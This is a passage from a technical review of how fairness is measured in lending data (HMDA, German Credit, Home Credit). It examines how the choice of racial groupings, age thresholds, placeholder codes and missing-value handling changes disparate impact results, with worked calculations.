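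HMDA studies also differ in which groups they compare. *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing* (2025) uses 83,808 applications from Wisconsin in 2022 and keeps only Black and non-Hispanic white borrowers. Lenders approved 48.6% of the Black applicants and 67.9% of the white ones, a disparate impact ratio of 0.72. The paper compares these two groups because earlier studies had found the largest disparities between them, so its ratio isn't necessarily typical of minority applicants in general.

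*Fairness-aware Contextual Dynamic Pricing with Strategic Buyers* (2025) instead merges everyone who isn't white into one group. Its extract has 480,776 loans from 2022, 78% of them to white borrowers. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?*, use the same grouping with 2024 data. They match each applicant with a financially similar person from the other group who had the same outcome, then check whether the model relied on the same features for both. Because a Black applicant's match is always white, the check never directly compares Black and Asian applicants, even though a model could weigh their finances differently.

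Agarwal and colleagues group applicants by neighbourhood and leave out individual race altogether, although a white applicant can live in a mostly Black neighbourhood.

The treatment of Hispanic people matters too. Suppose lenders receive applications from 800 non-Hispanic white people, 200 Hispanic white people and 200 Black people, and deny 18%, 32% and 38% of them respectively:

| Comparison | Approved, first group | Approved, second group | Ratio |
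|---|---|---|---|
| White and Black | 79.2% | 62.0% | 0.78 |
| Non-Hispanic white and Black | 82.0% | 62.0% | 0.76 |
| Non-Hispanic white and everyone else | 82.0% | 65.0% | 0.79 |

Including Hispanic applicants lowers the white group's approval rate in the first row and raises the minority group's rate in the last row, so the measured gap is smaller in both rows than in the middle one.

### One set of Chicago applications, two verdicts

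Rathod and colleagues published separate figures for seven racial groups in their 103,481 Chicago applications from 2023, so it is possible to test different groupings on the same data. The last column divides each group's approval rate by that of white applicants:

| Group | Applications | Denied | Ratio to white approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 73,799 | 20.9% | 1.00 |
| Black | 16,171 | 38.6% | 0.78 |
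| Asian | 10,149 | 21.6% | 0.99 |
| Joint | 2,219 | 15.1% | 1.07 |
| American Indian or Alaska Native | 691 | 40.8% | 0.75 |
| 2 or more minority races | 281 | 49.1% | 0.64 |
| Native Hawaiian or Other Pacific Islander | 171 | 45.6% | 0.69 |

Comparing only Black and white applicants gives

(100 − 38.6) / (100 − 20.9) = 61.4 / 79.1 = 0.78

which fails the four-fifths rule. To compare white applicants with everyone else, multiply each of the other groups' applications by its denial rate and add up the results:

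denied = 6,242 Black + 2,192 Asian + 335 joint + 282 American Indian + 138 multiracial + 78 Pacific Islander = 9,267

denial rate = 9,267 / 29,682 = 31.2%

ratio = (100 − 31.2) / (100 − 20.9) = 68.8 / 79.1 = 0.87

which passes. The lenders' decisions are the same in both calculations. Asian applicants make up 34% of the merged group, and lenders denied them about as often as white applicants, so they pull the group's average up. Joint applications had the lowest denial rate of all. Leaving them out of the merged group lowers the ratio from 0.87 to 0.85. Comparing Black applicants with everyone else gives 0.78 again, because most of the "everyone else" group is white.

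The merged ratio also depends on the mix of minority applicants in an area. In a hypothetical city, the only minority applicants are Black and Asian, and lenders deny each racial group at its Chicago rate. If Black people made up 20% of minority applicants, the ratio of minority to white approval rates would be 0.95. It would fall below 0.8 only if they made up about 89% or more. Two cities could have the same denial rate for each group and still have very different merged ratios, so ratios from different places are hard to compare.

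### Income bins and seven groups

Rathod and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether a routine preprocessing step, sorting incomes into bins, makes racial disparities worse. They first divided the applicants into five income bins of about 20,700 people each. For each bin, they compared each group's share of the bin with its share of the whole dataset:

bias = | group's share of the bin − group's share of all applicants |

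The score for a set of bins is the largest of these gaps. For example, Black applicants make up 15.6% of the dataset, so a bin where they made up 25.2% would have a gap of 9.6 percentage points. The actual score for race was 9.63 points.

The paper overstates this by describing it as bias that standard binning "introduces". Black applicants had an average income of $99,000, compared with $139,000 for white applicants, so any division by income will put more Black applicants in the lower bins. The score for sex was even higher, at 25.14 points, probably because joint applicants, with two incomes, tend to fall in the higher bins.

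They then tried "fair binning", an algorithm from Asudeh and colleagues that moves the boundaries between bins until no group's share of any bin differs from its overall share by more than a set tolerance. The algorithm has to keep incomes in order, so it can't move people individually. With all seven racial groups, it found no solution for income at a tolerance of 3, 4 or 5 points. It succeeded only at 8 points, where the bins differed from equal size by an average of 29.4%, up from 1.5%. For loan amount, it succeeded at 6 points, with an average difference of 23.5%.

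Rathod and colleagues blame the number of groups, because each one adds a condition that every bin must meet. Asudeh and colleagues had mostly tested the algorithm on two groups. But the smallest groups were probably not the obstacle. If all 691 American Indian applicants were in one bin of 20,700 people, they would make up 3.3% of it, 2.7 points more than their share of the dataset. The Pacific Islander and multiracial groups are smaller still. In bins of roughly that size, none of the three could exceed even the 3-point tolerance, so the larger groups must have caused most of the difficulty.

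They suggest repeating the test with only Black and non-Black applicants at a tolerance of 3 points. They expect the bins to stay almost equal in size but haven't run this test. Merging the other groups would remove some conditions, but it wouldn't change the difference between Black and white incomes, so the problem might remain.

Rathod and colleagues searched for "association rules", combinations of facts that often occur together, such as high debts and a denial. They found the same three denial rules whether or not the bins were fair. All three were based on a high debt-to-income ratio, and none included race. However, the search excluded any combination found in fewer than 10% of applications. Denied Black applicants made up only about 6%, so no rule linking Black applicants to denials could have appeared. Every group other than white and Black applicants made up less than 10% of the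 whole dataset, so no rule could include them. Rathod and colleagues acknowledge that the threshold was too high to find patterns for minorities.

### When the grouping changes which model looks fairest

Samad and colleagues compared the same five models' errors for two pairs of groups: non-Hispanic white and Black applicants, then non-Hispanic white applicants and all people of color. Denial is the positive class here, so a true positive is a denial that the model predicted. The gaps, in percentage points, were:

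| Model | True positive gap, Black | True positive gap, people of color | False positive gap, Black | False positive gap, people of color |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 6 | 3 | 10 | 0 |
| K-nearest neighbours | 5 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Decision tree | 11 | 10 | 17 | 9 |
| Naive Bayes | 14 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Random forest | 24 | 17 | 43 | 21 |

Every gap is smaller for people of color as a whole than for Black applicants alone, and the ranking of the models also changes. Naive Bayes, a simple model based on probabilities, has the second-largest true positive gap for Black applicants but no measurable gap for the larger group. A lender choosing the model with the smallest true positive gap would pick k-nearest neighbours, which copies the outcomes of the most similar applicants, if it measured the gap for Black applicants, and naive Bayes if it measured the gap for all people of color.

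Black applicants made up less than a third of the people of color in the national data, so errors that affect them can disappear in the average for the whole group. For their main results, Samad and colleagues included only Black and non-Hispanic white applicants, citing the history of housing discrimination.

### DualFair's 27 subgroups

*Developing a Novel Fair-Loan Classifier through a Multi-Sensitive Debiasing Pipeline* (Singh, Singh and colleagues, 2022) presents DualFair, a mitigation method that divides applicants by race, sex and ethnicity at the same time to try to avoid reducing them to two groups. Each attribute has three values, one of which is "joint", so there are 27 subgroups. DualFair deletes rows from large subgroups and adds synthetic rows to small ones until every subgroup has the same number of approvals and the same number of denials. It then tests each applicant with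 all 27 combinations and deletes those for whom the model's prediction changes.

DualFair has 27 subgroups, but its only values for race are white, Black and joint. Singh and colleagues dropped Asian, American Indian, Pacific Islander and multiracial applicants and encouraged future researchers to include everyone. Their introduction describes Asian Americans as privileged, along with white people, but studies that compare white people with everyone else put Asian Americans in the unprivileged group.

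They also created a fairness measure that doesn't need a privileged group. It is the share of applicants whose prediction changes for at least one of the 27 combinations. On national data from 2018 to 2020, DualFair reduced this share from 1.7% to 0.4%. The share also fell in four of the six states they tested, but rose in Illinois and Washington. For comparison with earlier work, they also calculated the average odds difference. That measure needs two groups, so they left out joint applicants and compared only Black and white people. The race gap fell in all seven tests, from 0.017 to almost zero in the national data.

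These results probably overstate how well DualFair works, because Singh and colleagues applied it to the test data as well as the training data. They therefore computed the "after" scores on a rebalanced set of applicants, from which DualFair had already deleted the kind of case their new measure counts.

DualFair also requires at least one approval and one denial in every subgroup. Using all seven racial categories would create 7 × 3 × 3 = 63 subgroups. In Chicago, the 171 Pacific Islander applicants would be spread over nine of these subgroups, an average of 19 people each, and some could easily be empty.

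### Are two groups enough?

Some researchers use two groups because their method can't handle more. Abdu and colleagues quote a paper that coded the privileged group as 1 and everyone else as 0 because some of the algorithms it tested required this. Popoola and Sheppard's method also depends on each applicant having one opposite group.

This constrains many mitigation methods, but not measurement. Rathod and colleagues compared each group with white applicants. Atif and Giudici extend their fairness measure to several groups by averaging it over every possible pair, with equal weight for each pair. The seven Chicago groups would form 21 pairs. Of these, 15 would include at least one of the three smallest groups, which together make up 1.1% of applicants, and only one would compare Black and white applicants.

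Small samples are a better reason for merging groups. Within Rathod and colleagues' five financial clusters, ten of 45 comparisons by race, ethnicity and sex had approval-rate ratios below 0.8. All ten were by race, and seven involved groups of 33 to 128 people. The lowest ratio, 0.25, came from 34 Pacific Islander applicants with very high debts, two of whom got a loan. Five more approvals would have raised the ratio above 0.8. Even if the white approval rate is treated as exact, the ratio's 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.03 to 0.85.

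Merging American Indian, Pacific Islander and multiracial applicants with larger groups produces a more stable number, but that number barely reflects how lenders treated them. If lenders had denied all 1,143 of these applicants in Chicago, the ratio for white applicants against everyone else would still have been 0.84, a pass. Researchers can instead report the small groups separately with confidence intervals, or use more data, such as the national file for 2023, which has almost 50 times as many records as the Chicago extract had before cleaning.

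Merging can hide gaps for larger groups as well. Across Chicago, Asian applicants had almost the same approval rate as white applicants. In the cluster with very high debts, however, lenders denied 84.8% of the 1,075 Asian applicants and 76.8% of white applicants, so the ratio of their approval rates was 0.65. The ratio looks dramatic because both approval rates were low, but the 8-point gap is too large to be noise in a group of that size. The gap doesn't prove discrimination, since HMDA lacks credit scores and applicants in the same cluster can still have quite different finances.

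There are also historical reasons to compare Black and white applicants specifically. *Beyond Fairness* (Lohia and colleagues, 2022) focuses on Black borrowers because of redlining, the practice of refusing mortgages or mortgage insurance in certain neighbourhoods, and its effect on wealth. It cites median wealth in 2019 of $184,000 for white households and $23,000 for Black households. This history supports comparing Black applicants with white applicants, but not comparing white applicants with everyone else, because that would combine Black borrowers with groups that have different histories. *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness* (2019) similarly objects to methods that treat racial groups as interchangeable.

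Using more categories still requires judgement. "Asian" combines Korean, Vietnamese and Indian applicants, among others, and someone has to decide how to classify multiracial people. In Abdu and colleagues' sample, only three of the 24 papers with specific categories explained how they classified multiracial people, and each did it differently. Mickel (2024), in *Racial/Ethnic Categories in AI and Algorithmic Fairness*, warns that readers may interpret the same category differently when a paper doesn't explain who is in it.

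Two groups are enough to test whether an algorithm can reduce a particular gap, if the paper names them accurately. A claim about how lenders treat minority applicants needs separate results for each group. Papers that have to merge groups can still report the number of applications and the approval rate for each original group, as Rathod and colleagues did, so that readers can calculate the ratio for any other grouping.

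## From dates and day counts to age groups

All three datasets record age, each in a different form. German Credit gives it in whole years. Public HMDA files from 2018 on give a range. Home Credit gives the number of days between the borrower's birth and the application, as a negative number. The form limits which age groups a researcher can compare.

HMDA gives age in seven ranges: under 25, 25 to 34, 35 to 44, 45 to 54, 55 to 64, 65 to 74, and over 74. A separate column shows whether the applicant is 62 or over. A researcher can divide applicants at 25 or 35, but can't compare people aged 25 to 60 with everyone else, because 60 falls inside a range. The age column also uses the code 8888 when age doesn't apply, such as for a company's application. A script that replaces each range with its midpoint and reads 8888 as a number will put these applications in the older group.

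### Days before the application

To turn Home Credit's day count into an age, researchers divide it by −365 or −365.25. The choice matters only for people close to a threshold. Take a borrower whose day count is −9,128:

−9,128 / −365 = 25.01

−9,128 / −365.25 = 24.99

This borrower's 25th birthday is three or four days away, so the second answer is right. The first formula ignores leap days, so it counts everyone as 25 about six days early and as 60 about 15 days early. Fewer than 2% of 24-year-olds would change groups, too few to affect a fairness score much.

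Rounding matters more because it can change which group a borrower belongs to. A borrower with a day count of −9,240 is 25.3 years old. Under the rule "old means above 25", this person is old if the researcher keeps the decimal and young if the age is cut to whole years. German Credit records age only in whole years, so the rule puts every 25-year-old in the young group. A researcher who applies the same line of code to Home Credit and keeps the decimals will put almost all 25-year-olds in the old group. Rounding to the nearest year causes a different problem, because it turns everyone from 24.5 up to 25.5 into a 25-year-old.

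### A job that starts in a thousand years

Home Credit also records time in the current job as a negative count of days. For people without a current job, the column contains the positive placeholder 365243, which as a day count would mean a job starting about 1,000 years in the future. Lenders rarely approve people with no income, so most of these borrowers are probably pensioners. Researchers can check this using the file's income type column.

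Suppose a dataset has ten borrowers. Eight have held their jobs for between 1 and 40 years, with an average of 6 years, and two are pensioners with the code. After conversion to years, the code becomes about −1,000, and the average time in a job is

(8 × 6 + 2 × (−1,000)) / 10 = −195 years

Removing all the minus signs instead gives an average of 205 years and makes the pensioners appear to be the most experienced workers in the data.

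Many models also need features on a common scale. One method subtracts the smallest value in a column from each value and divides the result by the column's range, so that everything falls between 0 and 1:

| Borrower | Scaled value without the code | Scaled value with the code |
|---|---|---|
| 40 years in the job | 0 | 0 |
| 1 year in the job | 1 | 0.04 |
| Pensioner | Blank | 1 |

With the code left in, the difference between 1 year and 40 years of work almost disappears. For a model that relies on distances between people, such as k-nearest neighbours, the column mainly separates people with jobs from people without them. Decision trees are less affected because they use only the order of the values and can separate the code from the rest with a single split.

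Ratios can reveal age by accident. Some researchers divide time in the job by age to estimate the share of a person's life spent in it. For a 40-year-old with ten years in a job, the ratio is 0.25. For pensioners, the numerator is always 365,243 days, so the ratio depends only on age: −16.7 at 60, −15.4 at 65 and −14.3 at 70. A model can therefore infer each pensioner's age from this feature, even if the researcher has deleted the age column to prevent that.

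These errors affect age groups unequally. Nearly all the pensioners are in the older group if the researcher compares borrowers under 25 with everyone else, but many are in the unprivileged group if the comparison is between people aged 25 to 60 and everyone else. It is safer to replace the code with a blank and add a yes/no column for people without a current job. That column is closely related to age, but the researcher can see it and decide whether to use it.

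### The cut at 25

Once age is in years, researchers have to choose a cutoff between younger and older applicants. Many papers on German Credit use 25, a threshold from *Classifying without discriminating*, a 2009 paper by Faisal Kamiran and Toon Calders. According to *Fairness in Credit Scoring* (2021), Kamiran and Calders found that the gap between the two groups was largest when they split the data at that age. *FairContrast* (Tayebi, Yazdani-Jahromi and colleagues, 2025) gives the same reason for using it.

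The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits discrimination by age, but *Fair Enough?* (2023) points out that it doesn't specify how to divide people into age groups. Applicants under 30 might do as well as those over 60, while applicants aged 20 to 25 do much worse than those aged 60 to 65. The act also protects older people more than younger ones. A statistically sound scoring system may use age, but it may not count being 62 or over against an applicant. Papers that cite the act but test only for bias against people under 25 don't examine the group it protects most.

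### Is a 25-year-old young?

The threshold of 25 has two versions, which differ in whether 25-year-olds count as young or old. *EARN Fairness* (Luo, Nakao and colleagues, 2025), a study of how people without AI training choose between fairness measures, puts borrowers under 25 in the protected group, so 25-year-olds count as old. By default, the current version of AIF360 treats people as privileged only if they are over 25, so 25-year-olds count as young. An older version of AIF360 counted them as old. Both AIF360 versions cite the 2009 paper, and researchers who rely on the default may get different groups after a software update.

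*Fairness in Credit Scoring* describes its groups as applicants below 25 and applicants older than 25, which leaves out 25-year-olds. Its summary of German Credit gives the figure 0.19, apparently the share of young applicants. If so, the paper counted 25-year-olds as young, because 190 of the 1,000 borrowers are 25 or younger.

With only the under-25s in the young group, the 700 training loans of Valentim and colleagues narrowly passed the four-fifths rule. With 25-year-olds added to that group, the full 1,000 loans fail it:

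| Who counts as young | Young borrowers with good loans | Older borrowers with good loans | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 25 | 62 of 105 (59.0%) | 428 of 595 (71.9%) | 12.9 points | 0.82 |
| 25 and under | 110 of 190 (57.9%) | 590 of 810 (72.8%) | 14.9 points | 0.79 |

*Joint Optimization of AI Fairness and Utility* (2020) reports the second result in another form: borrowers under 26 were 21% less likely than others to have a good rating.

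The different samples probably explain little of the change, because Valentim and colleagues tried to keep the same mix of ages and labels when they split the data. If they succeeded, the full file has about 150 borrowers under 25, of whom about 89 had good loans. That leaves about 40 borrowers aged exactly 25, of whom about 21 had good loans. Their rate of good loans, roughly 54%, is lower than that of the under-25s, so moving the 25-year-olds into the young group lowers that group's rate and raises the older group's.

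Neither verdict is reliable. If one more borrower in the young group of 190 had repaid on time, its ratio would have been 0.802, which passes. The 95% confidence interval for the second ratio runs from about 0.70 to 0.90, so the true ratio could be on either side of 0.8.

### Choosing the largest gap

A researcher who tries many thresholds and keeps the one with the largest gap will tend to overstate the gap. At any threshold c,

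observed gap at c = true gap at c + chance error at c

The search favours thresholds where the true gap is large, but it also favours those where the chance error happens to increase it. On average, the winning observed gap is therefore at least as large as the largest true gap, and usually larger:

average of the largest observed gap ≥ largest true gap

If age made no difference and 70% of borrowers of every age had good loans, the gap in the share of good loans between a group of 190 people and a group of 810 would have a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. A researcher who fixed one age threshold in advance would find an average gap of zero, but one who made ten independent comparisons of this size and kept the largest gap against the young would find an average of 5.7 points. Comparisons at real thresholds aren't independent, because dividing people at 25 and at 26 produces nearly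 the same groups, so trying ten of them would inflate the gap by less.

The search probably doesn't explain the whole gap in German Credit. The gap is 14.9 points, almost four standard errors from zero. The true gap at 25 is likely to be somewhat smaller, but age and repayment seem to be related in this file. A researcher could get a fairer estimate by choosing the threshold on some of the loans and measuring the gap on the rest, but with only 190 young borrowers to divide, the estimate would be imprecise.

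Even without chance errors, the largest gap shows only how different two age groups can look, not how different younger and older borrowers generally are. It also gives a mitigation method more to correct. Tayebi and colleagues reported that an ordinary neural network had a statistical parity difference of 0.31 on German Credit, about twice the gap in the data, and that their method reduced it to 0.01 with almost the same accuracy. Each figure is the largest gap from five runs. The same method might have shown a smaller improvement with a threshold of 30 or 35, where the initial gap was smaller.

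Deleting age after measuring the gap doesn't eliminate it. Kamiran and Calders (2012), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, trained a decision tree on German Credit with and without the protected attribute, which was presumably age, as in their earlier work. The gap in predictions was 11.1 points with the attribute and 9.3 points without it. A model can infer a lot about a borrower's age from other columns, such as time in the job.

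The threshold of 25 is also used on datasets where nobody chose it for its large gap. *Fairness in Credit Scoring* applies it to seven credit datasets, including Home Credit. The search in German Credit doesn't inflate the results for the other datasets, because it didn't use their data. But 25 may be an arbitrary age for their borrowers. In *Algorithmic decision making methods for fair credit scoring* (2022), a second dataset of consumer loans suggested a split at 23, but the paper used 25 to keep its results comparable with those of other studies.

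### Other ways to divide the borrowers

Recent work also uses other cuts:

| Work | Age groups in German Credit |
|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues (2025) | Under 25; 25 and over |
| Tayebi and colleagues (2025) | "Younger" and "older", divided at 25 |
| AIF360, current default | 25 and under; over 25 |
| *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) | Under 30; 30 to 40; 40 to 50; over 50 |
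| *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) | 25 to 60; everyone else |

Grouping the youngest borrowers with the oldest makes the gap much smaller. *Debiasing Credit Scoring using Evolutionary Algorithms* (2021) uses the same division as the last row, but two pairs of labels in its table of counts seem to be swapped. The table lists 806 borrowers outside the 25 to 60 range, which would mean about 650 people over 60, and 700 bad loans instead of 300. With both pairs corrected, 577 of the 806 borrowers aged 25 to 60 had good loans (71.6%), compared with 123 of the 194 others (63.4%).

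The corrected disparate impact ratio is 0.89, which passes easily. By subtraction, the group of 194 includes roughly 45 borrowers over 60, more than three-quarters of whom had good loans. They raise the rate of good loans in a group whose other members are all under 25. The printed table gives the same gap of 8.2 points but a failing ratio of 0.78, because it labels the rates of bad loans as rates of good ones.

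*Walk a Mile in Their Shoes* (2022) instead divides the full range of ages into three bands of equal width (up to 37, 38 to 56, and 57 and over). A random forest gave good ratings to 68% of people in the youngest band, 75% in the middle band and 72% in the oldest. The ratio of the youngest band's rate to the middle band's is 0.91. The paper also estimated that 75% of the youngest band would have received good ratings if their ages had been in the middle band and their other characteristics had stayed the same. These are a model's predictions, so they aren't directly comparable with the recorded loans, but a "young" group that extends to 37 will look less unusual than one that stops at 24.

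Using more age bands preserves more detail, but each band contains fewer people. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* therefore tests whether a gap is larger than chance would explain, given each group's size. If a model refuses 30% of people overall, for example, it must refuse at least six people in a group of ten before the test detects a disadvantage. The study combines its four age bands with sex and foreign worker status to make 16 subgroups. Each test set contains a third of the loans, about 333, so the subgroups average 21 people. Some subgroups were empty in some splits.

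Researchers can also keep age as a number while they train a model. *Individually Fair Gradient Boosting* (2021) fits a regression that predicts age from the other features and uses it to define which differences between people are related to age. It then trains a model to treat people similarly if they differ only in those ways. This avoids a threshold during training and uses the difference between a 30-year-old and a 60-year-old, which a division at 25 discards. It also rules out mitigation methods that need separate groups, such as reweighting the rows. The paper still needs a threshold for evaluation, because it reports gaps between age groups.

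## Missing values and who disappears with them

Researchers can group applicants by age, sex or race only if the data records those attributes, and many models can't use a row with any value missing. Researchers can drop the row, estimate the missing value, or treat "missing" as a separate category. Each choice changes either which people the fairness score covers or the information the model has about them.

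### Why a value is missing

Statisticians distinguish three kinds of missingness by what the chance of a blank depends on. Bhatti, Sandrock and Nienkemper-Swanepoel (2025), in *The influence of missing data mechanisms and simple missing data handling techniques*, explain them with the example of people who don't state their education. Lending has similar cases:

| Kind | The chance of a blank depends on | Example |
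|---|---|---|
| Missing completely at random | Nothing about the applicant | A bank loses a random box of forms |
| Missing at random | Only facts that the data records | Online applicants skip the income question more often than branch applicants, whatever they earn, and the file shows how each person applied |
| Missing not at random | The missing value itself | People with low incomes skip the income question |

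Write R = 1 for a blank. The first kind means that

P(R = 1 | all values, recorded or not) = P(R = 1)

and the second means that

P(R = 1 | all values, recorded or not) = P(R = 1 | recorded values)

If neither equation holds, the value is missing not at random.

If incomes are missing completely at random, dropping the incomplete rows only makes estimates less precise. If they are missing at random, a researcher can estimate them from people who applied the same way. If they are missing not at random, a researcher can't do this reliably without outside information. Researchers usually can't tell from the data which of the last two cases they have, because they would need the missing incomes to check. Bhatti and colleagues think disadvantaged people may deliberately leave out facts they expect to count against them, which would make it unlikely that values in fairness data are missing completely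 at random.

### Dropping, filling and flagging

Complete-case deletion drops every row that lacks a needed value. Many statistical packages do this by default. A 2012 review that Bhatti and colleagues cite found that 81% of studies across several disciplines used it.

Imputation fills the blank with an estimate. The simplest estimate is the column's median or its most common value. A regression can predict the missing value from the other columns, and nearest-neighbour imputation copies it from the most similar people. Multiple imputation fills each blank several times with different plausible values, and the spread of the results shows their uncertainty. Only 8% of the studies in the 2012 review used multiple imputation. Bhatti and colleagues left it out of their experiment because they knew of no accepted way to combine the fairness scores from the different copies of the data.

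The remaining option is to treat "missing" as its own category, which lets a model learn whether people with missing values repay more or less often than others.

The results can be far apart. In a hypothetical example, a lender approves anyone who earns at least 35,000. Of 100 men and 100 women who apply, 80 men and 50 women earn that much. But 40 of the 100 women leave the income field blank, and 30 of those 40 earn less than 35,000.

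| Treatment of the blanks | Women in the data | Women approved | Men approved | Disparate impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None needed (all incomes known) | 100 | 50% | 80% | 0.63 |
| Drop the rows | 60 | 67% | 80% | 0.83 |
| Fill in the median income | 100 | 80% | 80% | 1.00 |
| Separate category, which the lender refuses | 100 | 40% | 80% | 0.50 |

Of the 160 people who gave an income, 120 earn at least the cutoff of 35,000, so the median is above it and imputation gives all 40 women with missing incomes a passing income. A separate category for missing incomes treats these women alike, so the lender refuses all of them, including the ten who qualify. The two treatments that pass the four-fifths rule, deletion and imputation, conceal the women with low incomes by removing them or overstating what they earn.

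### German Credit's hidden blanks

The UCI Machine Learning Repository lists no missing values for either South German Credit or the Statlog version. In mlr-org's *Train Predict Evaluate Basics Solution* (2025), a tutorial that uses a corrected copy of the data, a summary function also counts zero missing values in the savings column, even though the column's most common value, with 603 borrowers, begins with "unk", for "unknown".

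The code's full meaning is "unknown or no savings account", so a borrower who told the clerk she had no savings has the same code as one whose savings the clerk never established. The property column has a similar code, "unknown or no property", for 282 borrowers. In *Mitigating Credit Risk in Banking*, a set of workshop slides, Raco checks the file for blanks, finds none, and renames the savings code "no_sav". The new name labels 60% of the borrowers as having no savings, although their savings may have been unknown.

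Nobody can now separate the unknown answers from the real zeros. If researchers treated the whole code as missing and dropped everyone with an ambiguous answer in either column, at most 397 of the 1,000 borrowers would remain, and possibly as few as 115. This would also change the base rate of bad loans. According to the percentages from the University of Hamburg, 217 of the 603 borrowers with the savings code had bad loans (36%), compared with 83 of the other 397 (21%).

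The simplified Kaggle file has the opposite problem, because it has blanks where the original has answers. The copy on OpenML has 394 blanks for checking accounts and 183 for savings, spread over 478 rows. These are the numbers of people whom the Statlog code table describes as having "no checking account" and "unknown/ no savings account". Even if the Statlog table were right, the first of these would be a fact about the borrower, not a gap in the records. With the corrected meanings, the blanks cover the customers with the most money:

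| Column | Blanks in the simplified file | Corrected meaning | Bad loans among the blanks | Bad loans among everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking account | 394 | 200 DM or more, or regular salary | 46 (12%) | 254 of 606 (42%) |
| Savings | 183 | 1,000 DM or more | 32 (17%) | 268 of 817 (33%) |

Dropping the incomplete rows leaves 522 borrowers and removes many of the bank's safest ones. The two columns have 577 blanks in 478 rows, so 99 people lack both values. The share of bad loans rises from 30% to between 43% and 49%, depending on how many of those 99 had bad loans. Deletion also shrinks the gap between older and younger borrowers if older borrowers hold more of the well-funded accounts, because it then removes good loans mainly from the older group.

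Filling the blanks with the most common value is hardly better. For checking accounts, that value is the lowest category, which has 274 people, 49% of them with bad loans. Imputation adds the 394 people whose value was blank because they had no account, 12% of whom had bad loans. The merged category has 668 people, 27% of them with bad loans, and a model can no longer use this column to tell the two groups apart.

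Some fairness software keeps the distinction. A notebook for the fair-scoring toolkit, which loads the simplified file from OpenML, fills the blank fields with "no_inf" and then turns each category into a yes/no column. *Modified German Credit data dataset*, the documentation for a version in R, uses "not_known". A model trained on either file can still learn that these borrowers are good risks, but a person who reads the model's explanation will conclude that the bank did best with customers it knew nothing about.

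### Not provided, not applicable and exempt

HMDA data has several kinds of gap, and researchers lose useful information if they turn all of them into the same blank:

| Entry | Reason | What an imputed value would be |
|---|---|---|
| Not provided | The applicant declined to answer | A guess at a fact about the applicant |
| Not applicable | There is no such fact, for example because the applicant is a company | An invention |
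| Exempt | The law lets a small lender leave the field out | A guess at something the lender may know |

In their Chicago data, Rathod and colleagues replaced both "NA" and "Exempt" with nulls so that they could convert the financial fields to numbers. A separate column recording why each value was missing would have preserved the distinction between the two. Dropping the exempt rows disproportionately removes applicants to small lenders, who may differ from applicants to large banks.

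Race is often missing too. *Banks are omitting data about race from home loans* (del Castillo, 2024), an article in *Fortune*, describes a 2024 report by the fair-lending group NCRC, which found that more than 12% of borrowers don't state their race. Online applicants can decline to answer, but when in-person applicants leave race blank, the lender has to fill it in, as it does for sex. The share of blanks therefore depends partly on how people apply.

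The gap is much larger for loans that lenders sold to other companies. NCRC found that 90% of these records have no demographic data, because a company that buys a loan doesn't have to report the borrower's demographics. Seven of the ten largest buyers in 2023 left the information out. Jason Richardson, a co-author of the report, told del Castillo that leaving it out had been rare a few years earlier and that Citibank "pioneered this practice". Citi declined to comment.

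Most studies of lenders' decisions drop purchased loans, so missing race data on those loans barely affects their results. It matters more for Samad and colleagues, who count purchased loans as approvals. If about 90% of purchased loans have no recorded race, most of them can't contribute to any racial group's approval rate, and the rest come from buyers that chose to report race.

NCRC also changed how it treats missing race data. Richardson said people used to assume that borrowers who didn't choose a race were more likely to be white. NCRC now believes these borrowers are about as diverse as the rest and leaves them out of its calculations. On that basis, Hispanic borrowers took out 16.5% of home-purchase loans in 2023. If 12% of the loans had no recorded race or ethnicity, keeping them in the total would have lowered that share to 14.5%. An increase from an older NCRC figure could therefore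 come partly from the new method.

### The 28,140 missing applicants in Chicago

Rathod and colleagues published the number of rows left after each cleaning step:

| Step | Rows left | Rows lost |
|---|---|---|
| Keep originated and denied applications | 134,894 | |
| Remove those without race, sex or ethnicity | 106,754 | 28,140 (20.9%) |
| Remove those without a valid income | 104,477 | 2,277 (2.1%) |
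| Remove the highest and lowest incomes | 103,481 | 996 (1.0%) |

In the final data, the ratio of Black to white approval rates was 0.78, which fails the four-fifths rule. The paper doesn't give a denial rate for the 28,140 people who were removed at the second step, so estimating their effect on the ratio requires assumptions.

Suppose that none of them has a recorded race and that their racial mix matches the final data. About 20,000 would then be white and 4,400 Black. Adding them to the final data, with different denial rates, gives:

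| Assumed denial rate of the missing applicants | Black applicants denied | White applicants denied | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the recorded rate for their race | 38.6% | 20.9% | 17.7 points | 0.78 |
| 30% for both races | 36.8% | 22.8% | 13.9 points | 0.82 |
| 60% for Black applicants, 20.9% for white applicants | 43.2% | 20.9% | 22.3 points | 0.72 |

For the second row, the calculation is

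Black applicants: (6,242 + 0.30 × 4,400) / (16,171 + 4,400) = 36.8%

white applicants: (15,424 + 0.30 × 20,000) / (73,799 + 20,000) = 22.8%

and the ratio is 63.2 / 77.2 = 0.82, which passes the four-fifths rule. Any shared denial rate below about 65% would raise the ratio above 0.8. Equal rates for the two races may be unlikely, given the gap among everyone else, but the published failure depends on assuming that the missing applicants resemble the recorded ones. In the most extreme cases, where lenders approved everyone missing from one race and denied everyone missing from the other, the ratio would be 0.58 or 1.12.

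Rathod and colleagues did check a later and smaller loss. For their cluster analysis, they dropped another 3,957 rows with a blank financial field. The overall denial rate barely changed, from 23.9% to 23.5%, and they concluded that the dropped rows introduced no outcome bias. The two rates imply something else about the people in those rows:

denied among the dropped rows ≈ 0.239 × 103,481 − 0.235 × 99,524 ≈ 1,340

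That is about 34% of the 3,957, or between 31% and 37% allowing for rounding. Lenders denied these applicants far more often than the others, but there were so few of them that deleting them hardly changed the overall rate. Comparing overall rates before and after deletion is therefore a weak test. Researchers would do better to compare the dropped rows with the kept ones, separately for each group.

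### Guessing race from name and place

Instead of dropping people with no recorded race, an analyst can estimate it. One widely used method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, combines the racial mix of people with the applicant's surname and the distribution of each race across neighbourhoods. With only two races, the calculation is

odds that the applicant is Black = (Black share of the surname / white share of the surname) × (share of all Black people who live in the neighbourhood / share of all white people who live there)

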